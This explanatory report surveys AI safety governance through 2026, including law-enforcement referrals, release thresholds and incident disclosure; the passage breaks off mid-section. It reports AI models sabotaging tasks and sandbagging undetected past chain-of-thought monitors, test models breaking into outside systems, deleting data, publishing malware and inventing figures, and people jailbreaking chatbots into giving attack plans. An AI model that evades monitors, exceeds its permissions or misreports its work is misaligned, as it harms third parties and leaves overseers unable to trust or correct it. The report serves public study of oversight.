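Investigators can sometimes trace a whole network from one suspicious account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an August inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts. It led to a fake research institute, supposedly based in Israel, whose website carried stolen academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts. The campaign seemed to have reached few people.

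OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that sounded more engaging and more like a native speaker's. OpenAI publishes such threat reports several times a year, and its *Safety* news page lists another from October 2026 on "false front" operations. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, publishes similar reports. In November 2025 it described how a group that it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

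Other companies can learn about new methods of abuse from threat reports, but the reports describe only selected cases, so they do not show how much misuse a developer missed. No AI developer regularly publishes an equivalent of the platforms' prevalence figures.

The regularly published figures cover narrower subjects. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent NCMEC 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse between January and June 2026, up from about 75,000 in the same months of 2025. Governments made 620 requests for data about users, 146 for the content of their conversations, and 28 emergency requests.

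Child abuse reports rose by two-thirds, but abuse may not have grown as much. ChatGPT gained users, and detection may have improved. OpenAI also notes, in comments on an earlier report, that it may send several reports about one user or file. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new detection tool that other companies can use, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

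### When to report a user to the police

No general American law requires a company to report a user who seems likely to commit murder, so OpenAI wrote its own rule. A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, led to an international dispute over that rule in 2026.

The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". The company banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

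After the attack, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI why the company had not referred the account to the police. Reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in it. OpenAI had since relaxed its referral criteria, with help from mental health and police experts, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

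OpenAI had made this change several months before the letter. O'Leary did not mention any review of older bans under the new criteria, though such a review might have identified the case before the attack. The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had a second account. Banning a user can stop a chatbot from assisting an attack, but it doesn't protect anyone the user already intends to hurt, and the company may lose track of a person it has reason to worry about.

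#### The case for a high threshold

Would-be killers are so rare that even accurate software mostly flags innocent people. Suppose that 900 of 900 million users are planning an attack, and that a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Staff then review the flagged users, clearing 99.9% of the innocent people and leaving 90% of the planners flagged.

| Invented case | Real planners | Innocent users |
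|---|---|---|
| All users | 900 | About 900 million |
| Flagged by software | 891 | About 900,000 |
| Referred to the police | 802 | About 900 |

More than half of the people referred to the police would be innocent, even if reviewers made very few mistakes. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone who is mentally ill. If people expect such visits, some may stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

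An arrest in Brazil shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a referral. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. A court released the man after 54 days with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If the account is accurate, OpenAI may have saved a child's life, but investigators should have had both sides of the conversation.

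#### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

The false-alarm rate is a weaker defense for OpenAI in this case because staff had already examined the account. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed it saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). If that is true, OpenAI's decision-makers received the warning and rejected it, much as they had overruled the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off.

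OpenAI's Sam Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. In September, after 30 new lawsuits, Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

The province then sued OpenAI in California, claiming that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This is hard to establish because the police had already visited the family home several times in earlier years over mental health concerns. A call might have added an urgent warning to what they already knew, or it might have led to another inconclusive visit.

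The conversations would help to settle what OpenAI could have known, but the province's attorney general said that the company had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI also went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

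In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots, and that it had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI responds that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

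OpenAI is right about the licence, but its reply does not address the reason therapists have the duty. They may be the only people who know about a threat. A court could create a narrow duty that applied only when a company's own trained reviewer had found a credible threat. This would spare companies from reporting every violent message, but it would repeat a problem with Europe's old rules for platforms, under which a company could acquire duties by searching for harm. A developer could avoid the narrow duty by employing fewer reviewers. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to require some monitoring, which would further reduce privacy.

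### The promise of a regular safety report

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo points out that the company did not break the number down by country or type of threat, report how many referrals led to arrests, or give a figure for any earlier quarter. At 900 million weekly users, 200 referrals would be about one for every 4.5 million users. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is too few or too many without knowing how many of the referrals were justified and how many threats OpenAI missed.

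*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes new restrictions from the same announcement. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. It will not give teenagers practical information about weapons or security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. It will also be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the user's account if this happens repeatedly.

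OpenAI made these changes after an attack, but they are anticipatory for the next one. They will inconvenience some honest people, such as historians of school shootings. The rules for teenagers also depend on software that estimates a user's age. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) had pointed out this weakness in August, when OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

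OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover violence and other safety problems in the second half of 2026, with anonymised examples and data on how well the safeguards work. This would give the company the regular schedule Adler had asked for. But OpenAI has not listed the metrics it will publish, so it could keep its promise without repeating the mental health estimates of October 2025.

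## Tests and thresholds before a model's release, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI repaired their chatbots after users found the faults. A developer can't reasonably rely on that method for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the irreparable harm in the first section's loss formula would be enormous, and even an immediate rollback would barely reduce it. From 2023, developers therefore began to test new models for abilities that nobody had yet used to cause a disaster.

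### From expert testers to capability thresholds

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before release. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity, looked for dangerous uses. OpenAI published the results in a system card, a developer's account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. The card described many risks, but OpenAI had not announced beforehand which test results would stop the launch.

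Anthropic tried to fill this gap in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Both companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. A developer sets a threshold before it knows whether its next model will reach it, so it makes the commitment when keeping it does not yet require any action.

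The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each ability has two levels. At "High", a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. At "Critical", a model could create a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

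### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a suitably equipped Astra can discover security flaws that nobody knew about and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended targets through them, with no human directing it along the way. The release went roughly like this:

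1. **Forecast.** In August OpenAI judged that Astra might reach the Critical level, and acted before it was sure. It announced on 18 August that it was pausing some model work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI compared this with June 2025, when it had strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology.
2. **Protection inside the company.** OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated it more strictly, and monitored every task in which it used tools. The monitoring software could page a person to stop a task.
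3. **A gate before internal use.** Astra had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend and stays within its permissions. A restricted trial followed before more staff could use it to write code.
4. **Red teaming.** Staff, outsiders and automated attackers tried to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI also repeated attacks that had worked on earlier models.
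5. **Outside testing.** Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, attacked Astra with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page.
6. **Safeguards.** OpenAI trained Astra to resist these attacks, added classifiers, and made the model more cautious with users it had flagged as a high risk. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.
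7. **Release decision.** On 3 September a limited set of organisations got access. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
8. **Monitoring.** Software checks customers' tasks for signs that Astra is exceeding its permissions, whenever the model uses tools.

Many of the results were good. In OpenAI's own prompt-injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, against 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so its failure rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

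Astra did worse than Sol in one respect. It was better able to control what it writes in its chain of thought, the working notes it produces before answering, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI pointed out that these failures came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to misbehave. That distinction is fair, but the finding weakens step 8, because the monitoring of customers' tasks is modelled on the internal system.

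Some comparisons in the card favour the new model by design. OpenAI had used automated attackers to build the fixed set of jailbreaks to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it, as OpenAI acknowledged. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

### Which harms can stop a launch

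A system card covers far more harms than the framework has thresholds for. For Astra, the difference looks like this:

| Harm | How OpenAI treated it |
|---|---|
| Large cyberattacks | Threshold, with required safeguards |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold, with required safeguards |
| AI that speeds up its own development | Threshold, with required safeguards |
| A model that exceeds its permissions | Tests that Astra had to pass before internal use |
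| Self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance | Scores, compared with the previous model |
| Help with violence | Scores, compared with the previous model |
| Refusing harmless requests | Scores, compared with the previous model |

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, so a bad enough score in the lower rows might have delayed Astra too. OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" for these tests, but a comparison with the previous model shows only whether the new one has improved. A parent who wants to know whether ChatGPT is safe for a 14-year-old needs to know what that bar is.

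### Anthropic's biology trial

A threshold is also hard to apply when no single number is enough to determine whether a model has reached it, as Anthropic found with biology.

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, and organisations have to apply for it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company's two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known kinds of weapon, and CB-2, for novel ones. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 placed the model above CB-1 but below CB-2.

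For version 5.2, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to work on difficult research problems with Mythos's help. One problem involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.
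- Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage problem, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. For rare earths it was 14 of 16.
- No submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mythos 5.2 helped people do 15 days' work in two days, assuming an eight-hour working day. But the resulting plans were poor, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

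Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards in detail, agreed with that decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. He complained that such assessments are "ultimately a function of vibes", though he thought most of the resulting decisions were good. He disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold for autonomy, which he thought the model had crossed. The testing organisation METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

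One alternative to a single number is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes roughly this form for misalignment. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from their known faults is low, that a severe unknown fault affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remains. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can challenge one of these claims without disputing the whole assessment.

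### How well the safeguards hold

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, published *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, a test of the four most-used chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to the report, GAO staff posed as ordinary users that spring and randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid.

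The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) obtained usable attack plans from all four chatbots it tested, each in less than 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards worked at first, by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO got round them with common methods. It confirmed through research, surveillance and interviews with experts that the information was usable. The companies generally replied that they would keep improving their products' safety.

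GAO did not say which chatbot produced which plan. Each chatbot faced only one scenario, so the test could not rank them. GAO also did not set out to measure how much harder the planning would have been with a search engine and a library instead of a chatbot. The developers have released newer models since the spring, and these may be harder to manipulate.

Neither scenario fits the thresholds well. A bombing could kill a hundred people, far fewer than the thousands of deaths that count as severe under OpenAI's 2025 framework, and it requires no biological, chemical or hacking ability. Help with such an attack belongs in the lower half of the table above, among the harms that OpenAI scores but has no threshold for.

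Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures. The company attacks each model with requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and reports the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. The last column below is a calculation of the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed, if each had the same independent chance p:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, ten attempts |
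|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% |

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from failures, which raises the chance that later attempts succeed, but may also lose their account after a few suspicious requests. An attacker who gets past the safeguards still needs materials, equipment and skill to make a working weapon.

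In Gray Swan's public contest in the second half of November, success depended heavily on the attacker's skill. More than 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, but they averaged 133 successes each. These results can reassure a developer worried about casual misuse, but the capability thresholds are meant for determined attackers.

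### Laws that require evidence

Developers began these tests voluntarily, but the law now requires some of the tests. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe any outside involvement in it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law does not require anyone to approve a model before its release.

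*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's: if they act early they may entrench bad rules, and if they wait they leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore makes companies produce evidence that later laws can draw on. The law lets them design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies some power to check the results. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen the wider system for evaluating models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

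The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. The developer must also run tests that include red teaming, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. As under the Digital Services Act, the developer makes the first assessment itself. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

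In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but because of the government's actions that summer, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice.

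### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw them. Singh reported for Reuters that the order concerned access by foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access for all users, perhaps because an online provider has no reliable way to check its users' nationalities.

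*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) reports that officials cited a possible jailbreak that could unlock the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed this. The government offered no clear process or standard of evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

Both models returned on 1 July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". That is a strong result against one known technique, but it does not show how well the model would resist a new one. Anthropic later published a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and set up a programme for reporting them.

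The government's order was anticipatory in one sense, because it addressed a harm that might happen. But it came after the launch, so people who had already begun to rely on the models lost access to them for 19 days. The government intervened earlier with GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would first offer the model only to customers whom the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI then scheduled the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

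A delay of 13 days is short, and OpenAI had already chosen to release DALL-E 2 to a small group first. The secrecy is a more serious problem because a developer that does not know the standard cannot prepare for it, and the public cannot tell whether the government is screening for danger or for something else. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

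### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI held back a new model over safety concerns before its release had begun. When the news spread in late September 2026, the decision was described as halting a rollout. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra and quoted OpenAI's explanation that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* also reported the decision.

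The concerns were whether the model stayed within its task and permissions, and whether it accurately reported its work to users. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, explained that an accurate report includes any actions the model could not complete. An assistant that reports a successful backup of a company's files when the backup failed could do great damage even if the user meant no harm.

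Neither problem involves a capability threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI released the GPT-4o update although its testers were uneasy about the model's behaviour. Seventeen months later it stopped a flagship model because of the model's behaviour, which suggests that its promise to treat such faults as reasons to block a launch had some effect. The decision also required relatively little sacrifice, since customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and by 17 November, seven weeks later, Gray Swan had published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

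Baronchelli thought OpenAI was right, and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

### Harms that nobody tested for

Testers can only look for harms that they or their software have identified in advance. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused a model built to work alone for long periods because a monitored internal trial revealed behaviour that its tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited staff access in July 2026. The model's persistence made it good at hard mathematics but also gave it more chances to do things that users had not authorised.

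Rare behaviour is difficult to find even when testers know what to look for. If a model does something harmful in a share p of its tasks, the chance of seeing no case in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a developer runs 54,000 simulated tasks, the number in OpenAI's simulation, and sees no case of a particular harmful action, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 18,000. At that rate, a model given a billion tasks by customers could take the action more than 55,000 times. The calculation assumes that the simulated tasks resemble real ones and that the model does not recognise them as tests.

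Developers answer that they don't rely on tests alone. OpenAI found the July problem in a small internal trial, stopped the model and turned the incidents into new tests, which is how staged access should work. A capability test also requires less imagination than a list of harms, because a tester who finds that a model can break into well-protected systems has reason for caution without having to predict whom an attacker would target.

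These replies work better for single models than for groups of them. Baronchelli's research suggests that tests of individual agents do not always predict how a group will behave. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not remove its cause. Developers would need to show that an improvement holds in situations they had not trained for. OpenAI does some of this with Astra, since half of the fixed jailbreak prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training.

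### Developers as their own examiners

A developer usually writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and profits from the launch. In August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic had just insisted that its own precautions were good enough for it to continue. Each company may have been right about its own models. But both were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios noted, so they had a financial reason to keep releasing products and to look careful.

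Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. Revising a threshold is sensible when it was set before any model came close to it, and Anthropic disclosed its changes. But if a company can change a threshold as its models approach it, the company's commitment is weaker than it first appeared.

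Defenders of the current system point out that developers understand their models best and already invite outsiders in. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested Anthropic's models, and Gray Swan publishes results whether or not they make a developer look good. Companies have also shown they will sometimes accept a delay. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason but wanted independent oversight, because such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process".

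Outside testers can have access to a model without having the power to stop its release. SB 53 makes their involvement public but lets the developer launch against their advice. The Commerce Department had the power to stop a model in June and used it without publishing a standard. A better arrangement would combine government authority with public criteria, to keep developers from overruling bad results and officials from inventing them.

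### What caution costs

OpenAI objected that the GPT-5.6 arrangement kept advanced tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and cybersecurity professionals. The objection is strongest for cybersecurity professionals, because a model that finds security flaws can help them make repairs, and each week of delay gives attackers more time to find the flaws first.

Safeguards also withhold benefits. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it made the filters deliberately cautious and passed blocked requests to a less capable model. This affected fewer than 5% of sessions. In August it cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

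The value of the change depends on which requests the new filter still blocks. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 150. If those 150 include all ten, 850 honest users benefit and no additional dangerous request gets through. If the new filter misses one, 849 biologists are spared an inconvenience, but one person gets a dangerous answer. Few people would accept that trade if the answer could plausibly help someone build a weapon, though many would if the risk were minor.

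Staged access can reduce this conflict by giving defenders a head start over the public. Anthropic gives Mythos to vetted laboratories and security teams, and OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities to more defenders after its first testers. However, the developer decides whom to admit, and honest people who cannot pass the vetting, such as a student or a researcher at a small hospital, are left without access.

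### Present harms to people's rights

Domino and Weedon object to the focus on catastrophe, arguing that warnings about runaway systems have distracted from what AI is doing to people's rights now. Developers and officials treat risk as a property of the model, so they look for technical fixes such as thresholds and classifiers. They give less attention to who is accountable and how an injured person can obtain a remedy. In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, the discussion was mostly about the model's abilities.

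The order of topics in OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra partly supports the charge. Of the seven points the company considers most important, the first five concern cyberattacks, jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring, while users under 18 appear at the end of the seventh.

Defenders of thresholds usually argue that they belong where a harm cannot be repaired, and that setting them does not stop a developer from working on other harms, such as suicide risk among teenagers. OpenAI tested Astra on self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and reported improvement on all of them. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that would have affected ordinary users.

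Some present harms cannot be repaired, though the defence assumes they can. Examples include a child's death and the spread of a fake nude picture of a girl among her classmates. These harms meet the test of irreversibility for a gate, and fall short only because OpenAI's definition of "severe" requires thousands of victims or enormous financial damage. Grok's image tool may have had thousands of victims within days, yet a test for dangerous ability in biology or hacking would not have delayed its launch.

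## Incidents before release and the review of training, 2026

Release frameworks such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's put the main safety decision shortly before a model's public release. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI assessed severe risks from models it had released, but only "in some cases" from models it used internally. This was reasonable as long as unreleased models could do little harm. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers while still being tested.

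### The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents

In early July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability compromised systems at the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach in mid-July without knowing whose model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They had taken test answers from Hugging Face's database and used four accounts on other services. OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and that it had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. It deactivated the unreleased model, a research prototype.

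Anthropic then searched its own records, and by September it had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during similar tests. In the most serious case, 15 outside systems installed malicious software that Mythos 5 had published. In another, Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet and the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew the claim about the models' beliefs. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

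The tests were themselves a precaution, meant to show before release whether a model had reached a capability threshold. But such a test runs a capable model with weak protection, and a review held after the results are in cannot prevent harm the test causes.

Such harm can also go unnoticed for months. One of Anthropic's four cases happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed it. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Because this search relied on Claude to judge its own behavior, outside confirmation would be valuable. Anthropic has given METR access to its staff and records for an independent investigation.

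### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, initially told the public more than OpenAI did. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's brief update. OpenAI later published a full technical report. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) claims that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. Both accounts could be true, because the team could have noticed the activity without knowing that it had reached another company.

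In September outside researchers revealed another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had written to external websites. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*).

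On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case.
2. Safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks: ready for disclosure, minor investigation or larger investigation.
3. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which generally involve other organisations, take longer, but OpenAI may issue an early notice.
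4. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident, but whose colleagues overrule them, can appeal to senior leadership.

Legal and security obligations can delay publication of the details. OpenAI released six reports along with the procedure, including one about a model that invented earnings data after failing to find the real figures. The earliest incident happened in October 2025, about 11 months before the public learned of it. The new targets should shorten such delays, but only for incidents that an employee notices and flags.

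#### Comparison with aviation and software security

American airlines have much less discretion. They must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident and of certain serious incidents listed in a regulation, such as a fire in flight. The board, which is independent of the airlines and manufacturers, investigates and publishes its findings. Pilots can also confidentially report smaller mistakes to a system run by NASA, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

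OpenAI's procedure has some of the strengths of the NASA system. Any employee can use it, and it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees report safety concerns anonymously and forbids retaliation against them. But OpenAI decides which reports qualify for disclosure, and appeals go to its own senior leadership, whereas a pilot's report goes to someone outside the airline.

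Software companies have a similar freedom with security flaws. The industry records these flaws on a public list called CVE, and OpenAI is one of the organisations that can add entries for flaws in their own products. Its CVE policy excludes problems with a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks. If a company stalls, the researcher who found the flaw can publish it, and many researchers set a deadline of 90 days. Outsiders can rarely do this with a test incident because the developer holds the records. The wiki was an exception because the posts were on a public site.

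OpenAI already had some reporting duties in Europe. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, it had signed a code of practice under which developers report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. Those reports go to the authorities, not the public, and thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki do not clearly fit either category. OpenAI's procedure therefore fills a gap, but it produces accounts of individual cases without the regular totals found in platforms' transparency reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether incidents are becoming more common.

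### Safety cases for training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's 28 September proposal for a lasting rule, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time).

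Researchers had discussed this idea since at least 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to justify deploying a system. A safety case for training is harder to make because the model does not fully exist yet.

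卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives a detailed account of the guidelines. The developer has to argue three things:

- **Alignment:** training will not teach the model to misbehave. People and software check the training tasks, for example for ones in which a model can score well by cheating. They also track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
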